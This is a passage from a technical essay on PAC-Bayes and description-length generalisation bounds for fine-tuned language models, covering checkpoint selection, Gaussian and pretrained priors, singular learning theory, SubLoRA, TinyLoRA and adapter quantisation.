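Olivier Catoni's version has a simpler form. Picard-Weibel and colleagues write it with a temperature $\tau>0$, which the user must choose in advance:

$$R(Q)\le\hat{R}(Q)+\tau\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)+\frac{1}{8n\tau}.$$

The proof reuses the ingredients of Hoeffding's inequality. For each model, Hoeffding's lemma caps the mean of $e^{(R-\hat{R})/\tau}$ at $e^{1/(8n\tau^2)}$. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same cap holds after averaging over the prior. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds its cap divided by $\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. One more step moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function $F$ of the model,

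$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[F]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{F}\big].$$

Setting $F=(R-\hat{R})/\tau$ and multiplying by $\tau$ gives Catoni's bound.

The best temperature would turn the margin into $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$, which has the same form as the union bound. But the best temperature depends on the KL term, which nobody knows before seeing the data. McAllester's bound has extra logarithms because it covers every possible value of that term. A later form, which *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) applies to a fine-tuned vision-language model, replaces everything after the KL term with $\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$. For 20 equally weighted checkpoints and 1,000 prompts, McAllester's original margin is 0.125 and the later one is 0.071. The union bound's margin is smaller still, at 0.055, because the KL term is the same whichever checkpoint is chosen, so the temperature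 can be set beforehand.

The KL term is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over models drawn from $Q$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero if the posterior equals the prior. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$ from a list, the term is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in the union bound. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to some region $A$ of the weight space, the term is $\ln(1/P(A))$. The term depends on how much of the prior's mass lies in the region that the data selected, and the number of parameters appears in none of these expressions.

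This KL term differs from the KL penalty in RLHF, which compares two distributions over responses. Two models can give nearly identical responses even when their weights are far apart.

### Choosing among M checkpoints

Tang and colleagues apply this theory to RLHF and begin with the simplest prior: $M$ candidate settings of the weights, each with weight $1/M$. If the posterior gives the candidates weights $q_1,\dots,q_M$, then

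$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m\ln(Mq_m)=\ln M+\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m\ln q_m\le\ln M,$$

because no $q_m$ exceeds 1, so no term in the last sum is positive. This is their Corollary 1. A developer who picks a single checkpoint pays exactly $\ln M$.

With 1,000 evaluation prompts and 95% confidence, choosing among 20 checkpoints gives a margin of $\sqrt{(\ln 20+\ln 20)/2000}\approx 0.055$, compared with 0.039 for a single checkpoint chosen in advance and 0.092 for a choice among a million. Choosing from 20 therefore widens the margin by less than two percentage points. If a developer keeps the best five checkpoints and answers each prompt with one of them at random, the term for choosing among checkpoints falls from $\ln 20$ to $\ln 20-\ln 5=\ln 4$, and the margin falls to 0.047.

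These figures use the one-sided union bound, with one scored response per prompt. The full theorem of Tang and colleagues covers errors in both directions and bounds the sampling of prompts and of responses separately, so its sampling margin for the 20 checkpoints, with one response per prompt and no KL penalty in the objective, is about 0.127. In their proof, they also choose the best temperature after seeing the data. This is harmless for selecting a single checkpoint, because the KL term is always $\ln M$, but for arbitrary posteriors the theorem needs a somewhat larger logarithm.

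The finite prior requires few assumptions about the checkpoints. They can come from a training method that nobody understands, and they don't have to be good. If all 20 fail on half the prompts, the bound will correctly give a high failure rate.

The corollary requires the list to be fixed without using the evaluation sample. A team meets this requirement if it trains on one set of prompts, saves 20 checkpoints and then scores them on another set. If the 1,000 evaluation prompts also supplied the gradient updates, a different draw of prompts would have produced different checkpoints, and a list made beforehand would have to contain every setting that training could have reached on any sample. For the 4-billion-parameter model of the previous section, the corollary gives no way to make that list shorter than the $2^{64{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings the computer can store. Smaller violations,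 like the reused test set in Seldin's example, are easier to miss. If a developer trains a twenty-first checkpoint in response to the first 20 scores, replacing $\ln 20$ with $\ln 21$ doesn't repair the bound.

Prompts are a more promising finite set, because training can search over them directly while the model's weights stay frozen. For an instruction of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a prior that treats every 50-token string as equally likely gives a complexity term of 576 nats, and with 1,000 examples the margin is 0.54. If the prior is instead a language model that gives each token of the instruction a probability of about 1 in 20, the complexity term falls to 150 nats and the margin to 0.28. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts by making the prior more informative. The prior may depend on data, provided they are separate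 from the examples used to measure the risk.

### Finite classes in the theory of RLHF

Finite sets also appear in a different branch of the theory, on how many comparisons RLHF needs to find a good policy. Papers in this branch often assume a finite class $\Pi$ of policies, or a finite class of reward functions, and prove that the shortfall of the learned policy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$ or faster. The formula resembles the checkpoint bound, but the class now contains everything that training could produce. If it contains every storable setting of 4 billion weights, the result is as vacuous as the margin of 471 in the previous section. Such theorems are useful for comparing algorithms, since the same factor appears for each of them, but they do not provide certificates.

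These papers usually also assume realisability, meaning that the class contains the reward function that generated the labels, or the policy that is optimal for it. They need this assumption because a sample-complexity theorem guarantees that the learned policy will be nearly as good as the best possible one, which no amount of data can ensure if every candidate is poor. The checkpoint bound doesn't need it, because it only compares a model's measured risk with its true risk. In DPO the two versions of the assumption are equivalent, because the formula that gives the optimal policy for a reward can be inverted to recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

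A class large enough to make realisability plausible has a huge $\ln|\Pi|$, and shrinking the class to reduce this term makes it less likely to contain a good model. If human labellers disagree because they hold different values, there may also be no single reward function for the class to contain.

### A Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights

To cover training itself, the prior has to spread over all the settings that training might reach while favouring those near the start. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a distribution centred on the pretrained model the natural prior for reinforcement learning, because the KL term then measures how far training has moved from pretrained behaviour.

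The posterior cannot be the trained weights alone. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out that a single point generally has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, so the posterior needs some noise as well. If it is a Gaussian of the same width around the trained weights $\theta$, the KL term has a short formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

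The number of parameters $d$ affects the KL term only through the distance, which adds up the squared changes of all the weights. If training moves each of the 4 billion weights by 1% of $\sigma$, the KL term is $4\times10^9\times0.01^2/2=200{,}000$ nats. With 100,000 preference pairs, the margin is then 1.0, which makes the bound vacuous. For an adapter with 10 million trainable numbers, each moved by the same 1%, the KL term is 500 nats and the margin is 0.05 with the same number of pairs.

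A larger $\sigma$ would shrink the KL term, but the guarantee applies to the noisy models and not to the clean one, and too much noise ruins their performance. Keeping a wide prior and narrowing only the posterior would make the KL term grow with the number of weights again. If the posterior's standard deviation is 1% smaller than the prior's, each weight adds about 0.0001 nats, so 4 billion weights add about 400,000 nats. Using the data to choose $\sigma$ from a list of 100 values fixed beforehand adds only $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

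The amount of movement a sample can support is proportional to its size, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models* also observes. For a margin of $\epsilon$, the KL term must stay below about $2n\epsilon^2$. At a margin of 0.1, this limit is 2,000 nats with 100,000 preference pairs and 20 nats with 1,000.

### Volume instead of parameter count

The Gaussian calculation treats every direction in weight space alike. But many changes to a large network's weights don't affect its output, and a posterior could spread out along those directions without increasing the risk. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how much room the posterior has to spread.

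If a model has one parameter $\theta$ and its risk exceeds the minimum by $\theta^2$, the excess is below $c$ on an interval of length $2\sqrt{c}$. The volume of parameter values that meet this standard therefore shrinks like $c^{1/2}$ as $c$ decreases. With $d$ parameters that all affect the risk in this way, the volume shrinks like $c^{d/2}$. Adding a parameter that has no effect to the one-parameter model leaves the exponent at 1/2. The volume also shrinks like $c^{1/2}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the model uses two parameters $a$ and $b$ only through their product and the best product is zero, because then $a$ can take any value while $b$ is near zero, and vice versa. A LoRA adapter, which is a product of two matrices, has redundancies of this kind.

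The exponent is the real log canonical threshold, written $\lambda$. It is at most $d/2$ and can be much smaller. Models whose excess risk is below about $1/n$ are hard to distinguish with $n$ cases. The prior mass of that region is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so a posterior spread over it has a KL divergence from the prior of about $\lambda\ln n$ nats, which is how $\lambda$ enters a generalisation bound.

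Wang and Yang turn this into a theorem about the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior density of each setting $\theta$ by $e^{-\omega n\hat{R}(\theta)}$ for some learning rate $\omega$. This is also the posterior that minimises Catoni's bound. Provided the loss satisfies a condition on its variance, and $\omega$ is small enough, the average excess risk over the best setting is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

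$$\frac{K}{n}\Big[\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\ln(2/\delta)+C\Big],$$

where $K$ depends on the loss and on $\omega$, $m\ge1$ is a whole number that accounts for logarithmic factors like the one in the product example, and $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. The bound falls roughly as $1/n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the earlier ones.

Wang and Yang consider, for example, filling in a partly observed table, such as users' ratings of films, by writing it as a product of two thin matrices. For 1,000 users, 50 films and factors of width 10, the model has $d=10{,}500$ parameters, so $d/2=5{,}250$, but their formula gives $\lambda=1{,}240$ if the true table has rank 2. For networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), they show that $\lambda$ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained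 network is.

These results explain how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise, but they don't yet yield a certificate for a language model. The value of $\lambda$ depends on the unknown truth, and Wang and Yang acknowledge that it is hard to estimate from data. The theorem covers the Gibbs posterior, but developers train by gradient descent. The constant $C$ can also make the bound depend on the dimension again. In the table example, the stated order of $C$ is the squared width of the factors times the total number of users and films, times a logarithm. Even without the logarithm and an unspecified multiple, this is 105,000, whereas $\lambda\ln n$ is only about 11,400 with 10,000 ratings.

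Volume can also be estimated directly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure how far a trained network's parameters can move in random directions before its outputs change noticeably, and convert the distances into a volume. They found that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions than networks that generalise well. They also estimated that random initialisation has about a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of producing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a small language model.

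That is 830 million nats, or about 39 bits for each of the 31 million parameters. The method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true figure may be lower. But on this estimate, a prior centred on random starting weights does no better than counting the bits a computer uses to store the weights. For a useful bound on a post-trained model, the prior has to include the information gained in pretraining.

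### How much prior mass a good bound needs

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, including Catoni's, the best bound any posterior can achieve depends only on how the sample risk is distributed under the prior. If two models make equally many mistakes on the sample, moving posterior weight from one to the other doesn't change the average risk, and the KL term is smallest when the two keep the proportions they had in the prior. So the best posterior reweights the prior according to sample risk alone, and the architecture affects the best bound only through the share of the prior at each level of risk.

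A prior's average risk is a poor guide to the bound it gives. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare two priors using 500 cases, a temperature of 0.01 and 95% confidence. The first is split evenly between a perfect model and one that is wrong half the time, so its average risk is 25%, and it gives a bound of 6.2%. The second consists of a single model that is wrong 10% of the time, and it gives a bound of 15.5%. The first bound is lower because half the prior's mass is on the perfect model, and a posterior concentrated on that model has a KL divergence from the prior of only $\ln 2$.

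They then compute how much mass a given guarantee requires. To certify a risk of at most $G$ with Catoni's bound, the prior must, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, put a mass of at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\,e^{-2nG^2}$$

on models whose sample risk is at most $G/(1-\alpha)$. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of digits, a guarantee of 1.5% error at 96.5% confidence needs a mass above $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on models with less than 1.65% error.

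Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that this demand is not trivial. A model that guesses each digit at random has a chance below $10^{-50{,}000}$ of doing so well. If a prior sorted the images perfectly into 20 clusters and left only the digit assigned to each cluster to chance, it would put a mass of about $1.9\times10^{-20}$ on good models, which is still far too little. With a perfect sort into ten classes and only their names left to chance, the mass would be $2.8\times10^{-7}$, which is enough.

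The requirement also rules out priors under which real labels are as hard to fit as random ones. A prior that gave the same distribution of sample risk for both would lead to the same bound for both, and no valid bound can be better than chance on random labels like those in Zhang's experiment. Picard-Weibel and colleagues think deep learning has no natural prior that makes real labels easier to fit than random ones. Very deep and wide networks with random weights, for example, give outputs that hardly depend on the input. Researchers often train the prior on part of the labelled data instead, but then the bound is strong only if that first stage of training has already generalised.

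### The pretrained model as a natural prior

A pretrained language model seems to be a good centre for a prior over parameters. How useful the resulting bound is depends on how much of the prior's probability mass around that model lies on models that do well at the task.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, came close to measuring this. They made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Restricting this prior to 64% of its mass gives a KL term of less than half a nat. This fits Picard-Weibel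 and colleagues' explanation that the KL term need not grow with the size of a network because a larger network can have a prior with more of its mass already at low risk.

A certificate needs an absolute standard, however, and doing as well as the original model is a relative one. Suppose we have 1,000 prompts and want to certify a failure rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. By the formula above, with $\alpha=0.1$, the prior must put at least 4 billionths of its mass on models that fail on no more than 11% of the sample. If the pretrained model already fails on less than 11%, the noisy copies around a large model probably meet this condition easily. If it fails on half, 500 copies are too few to detect a mass of a few billionths, so they give little evidence either way. The 0% for the smallest model therefore doesn't show that its neighbourhood is useless as a prior.

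Gan and Isola also turned the finding into a training method, RandOpt, which is nearly a literal case of the finite prior. It generates 5,000 noisy copies, scores them on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each answer. For the single best copy, the union bound gives a margin of $\sqrt{(\ln 5000+\ln 20)/400}\approx0.17$. The vote makes the method competitive with reinforcement learning, but it is harder to certify. If every possible committee of 50 is treated as a candidate, the logarithm of the number of candidates is 277 and the margin is 0.84. It is better to bound the average error of the 50 members, with a margin of 0.14, and double the result, because at least half the members must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. With a few thousand examples instead of 200, this would give a reasonable guarantee.

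Much of the good copies' improvement can come from formatting answers correctly. When Gan and Isola analysed the gains of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0% of the test questions were newly marked correct only because the answer was now in the required format, and 12.3% because the model now solved a problem it had previously got wrong. A bound can count both kinds of gain if its loss penalises bad formatting. But the large share of formatting gains weakens the idea that the neighbourhood is full of models with new abilities.

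In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from perturbing the weights, then left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the model's score for each token in its vocabulary. With the same selection and voting, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to all the weights raised it to 74.7%. When both methods had 5,000 candidates, their results were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting, though they don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights.

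Their result makes RandOpt's success weaker evidence for a special region of weight space. It does not change the certificate, because 5,000 candidates contribute $\ln 5{,}000$ to the bound's complexity term whether they differ in billions of weights or in one bias per token. It also suggests that a prior over far fewer parameters could work equally well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which repeated the random search, gives the geometric account more support, because the search found good copies where the region of suitable weights was widest. An adapter trained on the answers of such copies kept 48% of their improvement on GSM8K, while one trained in the same way on the answers of a conventionally trained adapter kept 92% of that adapter's improvement.

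A prior with plenty of mass on good models can still give a poor bound for the model a developer trained. The mass shows that some posterior has a small KL term, but a posterior around the trained weights may have a large one. At Gan and Isola's noise level of 0.005, moving each of 4 billion weights by 0.00005 gives a KL term of 200,000 nats, as computed earlier. The developer could replace the trained model with a sample from the Gibbs posterior, but sampling from that distribution over billions of weights is impractical. Keeping the trained model requires a shorter description of the update than its distance in all directions, and priors based on code length provide one.

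The independence condition also needs care. RandOpt's 200 examples come from public training sets, and GSM8K has been online since 2021. To get a certificate from a Qwen2.5 prior, one would have to know that the examples were absent from the model's pretraining text, which is not public. Olmo 3's pretraining text is public, so the condition can be checked for that model.

For tasks like these, the pretrained model supplies much of what Picard-Weibel and colleagues found missing, without using labelled data. Their complaint about explanation still holds, because the bound takes the mass near the pretrained weights as given, and Gan and Isola do not explain why pretraining puts it there. The evidence is also narrow, since the seven language tasks in *Neural Thickets* cover mathematics, programming, chemistry and short stories, and none tests whether a model is honest or refuses dangerous requests.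 Noisy copies that improved on one task tended to get worse on others, so the mass on models that do well on every task is smaller than the figures for single tasks. If seven requirements were independent and 60% of the copies met each one, 2.8% would meet them all. A share of that size would still contribute only 3.6 nats to the bound's complexity term, but nobody has measured the corresponding share for the properties that alignment training is meant to produce.

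## Measuring a fine-tuned model by the length of its weight update

Multiplying every weight of a model by 1.01 changes billions of numbers, so the KL term is huge under a Gaussian prior centred on the old weights. Yet anyone who has the old model could reproduce the change from a one-line instruction. A prior based on description length gives such changes high probability because they take few bits to describe given the old model.

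Suppose a developer, before seeing the sample, fixes a code that assigns each model a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. A model whose string has $L$ bits gets the prior weight $2^{-L}$, the probability that $L$ flips of a fair coin spell out that string. A sequence of flips can begin with at most one string of the code, so the weights add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), which is all the union bound requires of a prior fixed in advance. The weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$ that gave a margin of 0.19 in the discussion of Wilson's reply therefore corresponds to a description of 10,000 bits.

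### The Solomonoff prior and its computable stand-in

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on the shortest description that any program could provide. Fix a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and let $K(h)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $h$ and stops. The Solomonoff prior is

$$P(h)=\frac{2^{-K(h)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{h}2^{-K(h)}\le 1.$$

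Dividing by $Z$ can only raise the weights, so $\log_2(1/P(h))$ is at most $K(h)$. This prior is attractive because no code can describe a model in far fewer than $K(h)$ bits. For any code, a program can contain the decoder followed by the model's description, so $K(h)$ exceeds the length of the description by at most the length of the decoder.

No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute $K$ for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Running every shorter program to see what it prints doesn't help, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell them from slow ones.

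A bound needs only an upper limit on $K$, however, and any actual description supplies one. If a compressor fixed in advance stores the model in $C$ bits, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}\le K(h)\ln 2\le C\ln 2+2\ln C,$$

apart from a small constant. The term $2\ln C$ is the price of marking where the description ends. One way to do this is to write the number $C$ in binary in front of the description, preceded by a run of zeros that gives the number of binary digits. This takes about $2\log_2 C$ bits, or $2\ln C$ nats. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a more economical header, the Elias delta code, which for a description of 2,900 bits takes 18 bits instead of 23. In practice the Solomonoff prior is almost a formality, since the weights $2^{-L}$ from the fixed code are already a valid prior.

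With 100,000 i.i.d. cases, a margin of 0.1 allows 2,000 nats in total, as in the Gaussian case. At 95% confidence, the confidence term uses 3 of these and the header about 16, which leaves about 2,900 bits, or some 360 bytes, for the weight update. With 10,000 cases, about 270 bits are left for the update, and with 1,000 cases, 16 bits, enough for one number in half precision. Halving the margin divides the number of bits left by roughly four.

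An ordinary adapter is far too large to give a useful bound this way. The earlier rank-16 example adapts only a single matrix, but its 131,000 trainable numbers take up 2.1 million bits at 16 bits each. With 100,000 cases, the margin would be 2.7.

### Describing a whole language model

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining with such a prior. Pretraining starts from random weights, so they had to describe everything the model had learned. They trained GPT-2 models, a small early family from OpenAI, in a form they call SubLoRA:

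$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Gw).$$

Here $w$ is a list of between 5,000 and 200,000 trainable numbers. A fixed random matrix $G$ maps this list to all the entries of the thin LoRA matrices, whose products are added to the random starting weights $\theta_0$. A random seed reproduces both $G$ and $\theta_0$, so only $w$ needs describing. Near the end of training, Lotfi and colleagues restricted the entries of $w$ to 11 or 17 distinct values and stored them with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for more frequent values. They also counted the bits needed to record their settings. The grid of settings for the smallest model had 576 combinations, which 10 bits can distinguish.

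Their smoothing of the predictions, mentioned earlier, works as follows. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the smoothed model gives each token the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

Smoothing keeps every probability at or above $\alpha/N$, so the loss on a token, measured in bits, lies in a range of width $\Delta=\log_2\!\big(1+(1-\alpha)N/\alpha\big)$. This width multiplies Hoeffding's margin. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, the range is 18.8 bits wide, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A larger $\alpha$ narrows the range but makes the predictions worse. The value of $\alpha$ can be chosen after training, with a few extra bits to record the choice.

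The bound also requires the average loss over all training documents, which contain more than 9 billion tokens. Lotfi and colleagues instead evaluated 10,000 randomly chosen documents and added a second Hoeffding term, about 0.23 bits at $\alpha=0.1$, to account for the sampling. This reduced the computation from three days on eight graphics processors to 45 minutes on one.

For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound on the error in predicting the next token was 96.41%. With LoRA but no random projection, the error bound was vacuous. Models of up to 849 million parameters gave similar figures.

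A non-vacuous bound was therefore possible, but the certified model was poor. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it wrote ungrammatical strings that were mostly "the" and punctuation. The normally trained model had a bound of 70.76 bits.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A larger sample would allow a longer description. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, enlarged it by treating each token as a data point. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to dependent tokens. But take the loss $\ell_i$ on token $i$ and subtract its expected value given the preceding tokens $x_{<i}$. For a fixed model, the difference averages zero whatever came before, like the winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far the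 total of such differences can stray, and it has the same form as Hoeffding's. Combined with the usual union over models, it gives for $m$ tokens

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}\big]\le\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_i+\hat{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the root mean square of the ranges of the individual losses.

The left-hand side keeps the training contexts fixed and redraws only the token that follows each of them. It therefore differs from the population risk defined earlier, and the bound does not cover contexts missing from the sample. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the quantity is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They also estimated it for GPT-2 models and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, but this is weak support because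 they compared only four model sizes. The restriction to training contexts is a serious limitation for post-training, because a claim about alignment concerns prompts that nobody has tried.

The sample size is also much larger. The Amber dataset, a public collection of pretraining text, has 1.2 trillion tokens, so Lotfi and colleagues no longer needed SubLoRA. They instead described every weight in Meta's finished LLaMA models, using versions that store each weight in 2 to 4 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per weight takes 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to a bound on the error rate.

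They included the chat-tuned versions of LLaMA 2, the first post-trained models to appear in this line of work. At 2 bits per weight, the bounds were:

| Size | Next-token error, base model | Next-token error, chat model | Bits per token, base model | Bits per token, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 47.55% | 49.10% | 4.28 | 4.54 |
| 13 billion | 47.85% | 49.82% | 4.52 | 4.77 |
| 70 billion | 56.24% | 58.26% | 6.14 | 6.40 |

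Uniform guessing would give an error of 99.99% and a loss of 14.97 bits, so all the bounds are non-vacuous. Every chat model did worse than its base model, at 3 and 4 bits per weight as well. A base model and its chat version have the same number of weights at the same precision, so their complexity terms should be nearly equal, and the difference must come mostly from the measured loss. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that tuning for dialogue hurts generalisation in next-token prediction, but it is not surprising that a model tuned to answer users has become slightly worse at continuing web text, and this is not a sign of overfitting. The bounds do not measure whether its answers are helpful or safe.

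### Describing only the update

In those calculations, the description of a chat model included everything it had learned in pretraining. Someone who already has the pretrained model needs only the update to reconstruct the chat model. Lamb and colleagues therefore use a fixed decoder that contains the frozen base model, the random seed that generates the adapter's fixed parts, the rule for turning stored values back into weights, and the decompression program. The decoder takes a short string and outputs a complete fine-tuned model. Only the string counts towards $C$, so the base model adds nothing to $C$, whether it has 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.

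In a small experiment, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with SubLoRA from both pretrained and random weights, and the pretrained weights gave lower error bounds. When the task was to judge whether two Quora questions are duplicates, the bound was 35.27% from pretrained weights and 71.72% from random ones. On CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, the bounds were 38.89% and 53.42%. Both bounds from pretrained weights are better than the 50% error of random guessing, but the CoLA bound is worse than the error of about 30% from always answering "acceptable", since about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable.

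When the decoder contains the pretrained weights, the bound again requires that the cases it uses played no part in producing the base model. The LLaMA bounds avoid this condition because their description includes every weight. A developer may still choose among several base models after looking at the sample, provided all of them meet the condition and the description records the choice, which takes 3 bits for eight models.

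As with a fixed list of checkpoints, any training method is allowed. In their work on RLVR, Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with an ordinary rank-64 adapter, then train a much smaller adapter to imitate it, and describe only the small one. The search for a good model can therefore use far more parameters than count towards the bound.

### How small a useful update can be

This helps only if a short update can make a useful difference. Early evidence that it can came from work on intrinsic dimension. Researchers restrict training to a random subspace with $d$ dimensions, as SubLoRA does, and the intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which the model comes close to the performance of full training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta argued in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that this number is low for pretrained language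 models. The idea influenced the design of LoRA.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took it much further. Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about 3 million trainable numbers, because its thin matrices are as long as the model is wide. Their method, TinyLoRA, removes that dependence. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a frozen weight matrix $W$, which splits the matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it stretches them. Keeping the top $r$ directions gives the matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and the adapted layer uses

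$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iG_i\right)V^\top.$$

Each $G_i$ is a fixed random matrix of size $r\times r$, and Morris and colleagues mostly used $r=2$. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. Several layers can share these numbers, and if all layers share them and $u=1$, the whole model has a single trainable number. The decoder can recompute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from the pretrained weights and can generate every $G_i$ from a seed, so a description needs to include only the $v_i$.

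With 13 such numbers, stored in 26 bytes, reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives the starting accuracy as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Results on harder material are more informative. Morris and colleagues trained the same model on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

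| Trained numbers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 55.2% |

So 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from full training. At 16 bits each, they take 3,136 bits, slightly over the budget for 100,000 cases. For the 8,523 problems in this experiment, the margin would be 0.36 with 196 numbers and 0.10 with 13, not counting the bits for the choice of learning rate.

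Larger models also needed smaller updates. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

Updates of 26 bytes may not be enough for other models and tasks. Llama models improved much less than Qwen models at the same size, and hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the updates would be short because the answers were already in the weights.

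The other reason is that the result depends on the kind of training. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95%. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Their explanation is that a written solution contains many details that don't matter for the task, and a model trained to reproduce it has to learn those too. Some supervised tasks may not have this problem. Lamb and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to adapt safety classifiers, whose target is a short verdict, and get non-vacuous bounds with updates of comparable size. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so how many bits it takes to make a model more honest, or better at refusing dangerous requests, remains unknown.

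### Rounding the adapter

The length of a description depends on the precision of the numbers as well as on how many there are. Quantisation rounds each trained number to one of a few allowed values. Lamb and colleagues choose a number of bits $b$ and a scale $s$, and replace each $v_i$ with a whole number

$$z_i=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(v_i/s),\,-q,\,q\big),\qquad q=2^{b-1}-1,$$

where clipping moves anything beyond $\pm q$ to the nearer end. The decoder then uses $sz_i$ in place of $v_i$. With 2 bits, $z_i$ can be $-1$, 0 or 1.

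The scale has to be stored too, and each layer usually has its own 16-bit scale. For an adapter with one number in each of the 32 layers of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, the numbers take 64 bits and the scales take 512. Lamb and colleagues therefore use one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the union bound's margin falls from 0.45 to 0.18.

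A shared scale makes the rounding coarser. The smallest scale that avoids clipping is the largest $|v_i|$ divided by $q+\tfrac12$. At 2 bits, this scale rounds every number whose magnitude is less than a third of the largest to zero. For $b\le4$, Lamb and colleagues therefore also try smaller scales, which clip the largest numbers but round fewer of the small ones to zero. They keep the scale with the lowest overall error. The bound still holds after this search because the description includes the chosen scale.

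How far to round depends on the sample size. Under the classification loss, 2 bits per number gave the best average bounds on Lamb and colleagues' two smaller datasets, which had 792 and 1,344 cases. On the two larger ones, with about 29,000 and 300,000 cases, 4 bits did better because the model made fewer errors and the extra bits added little to the margin. Training a few precise numbers can also be better than training many coarse ones. For updates under a kilobyte, Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers outperformed 16-bit ones, even after allowing for their doubled size.

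### Merging models instead of training them

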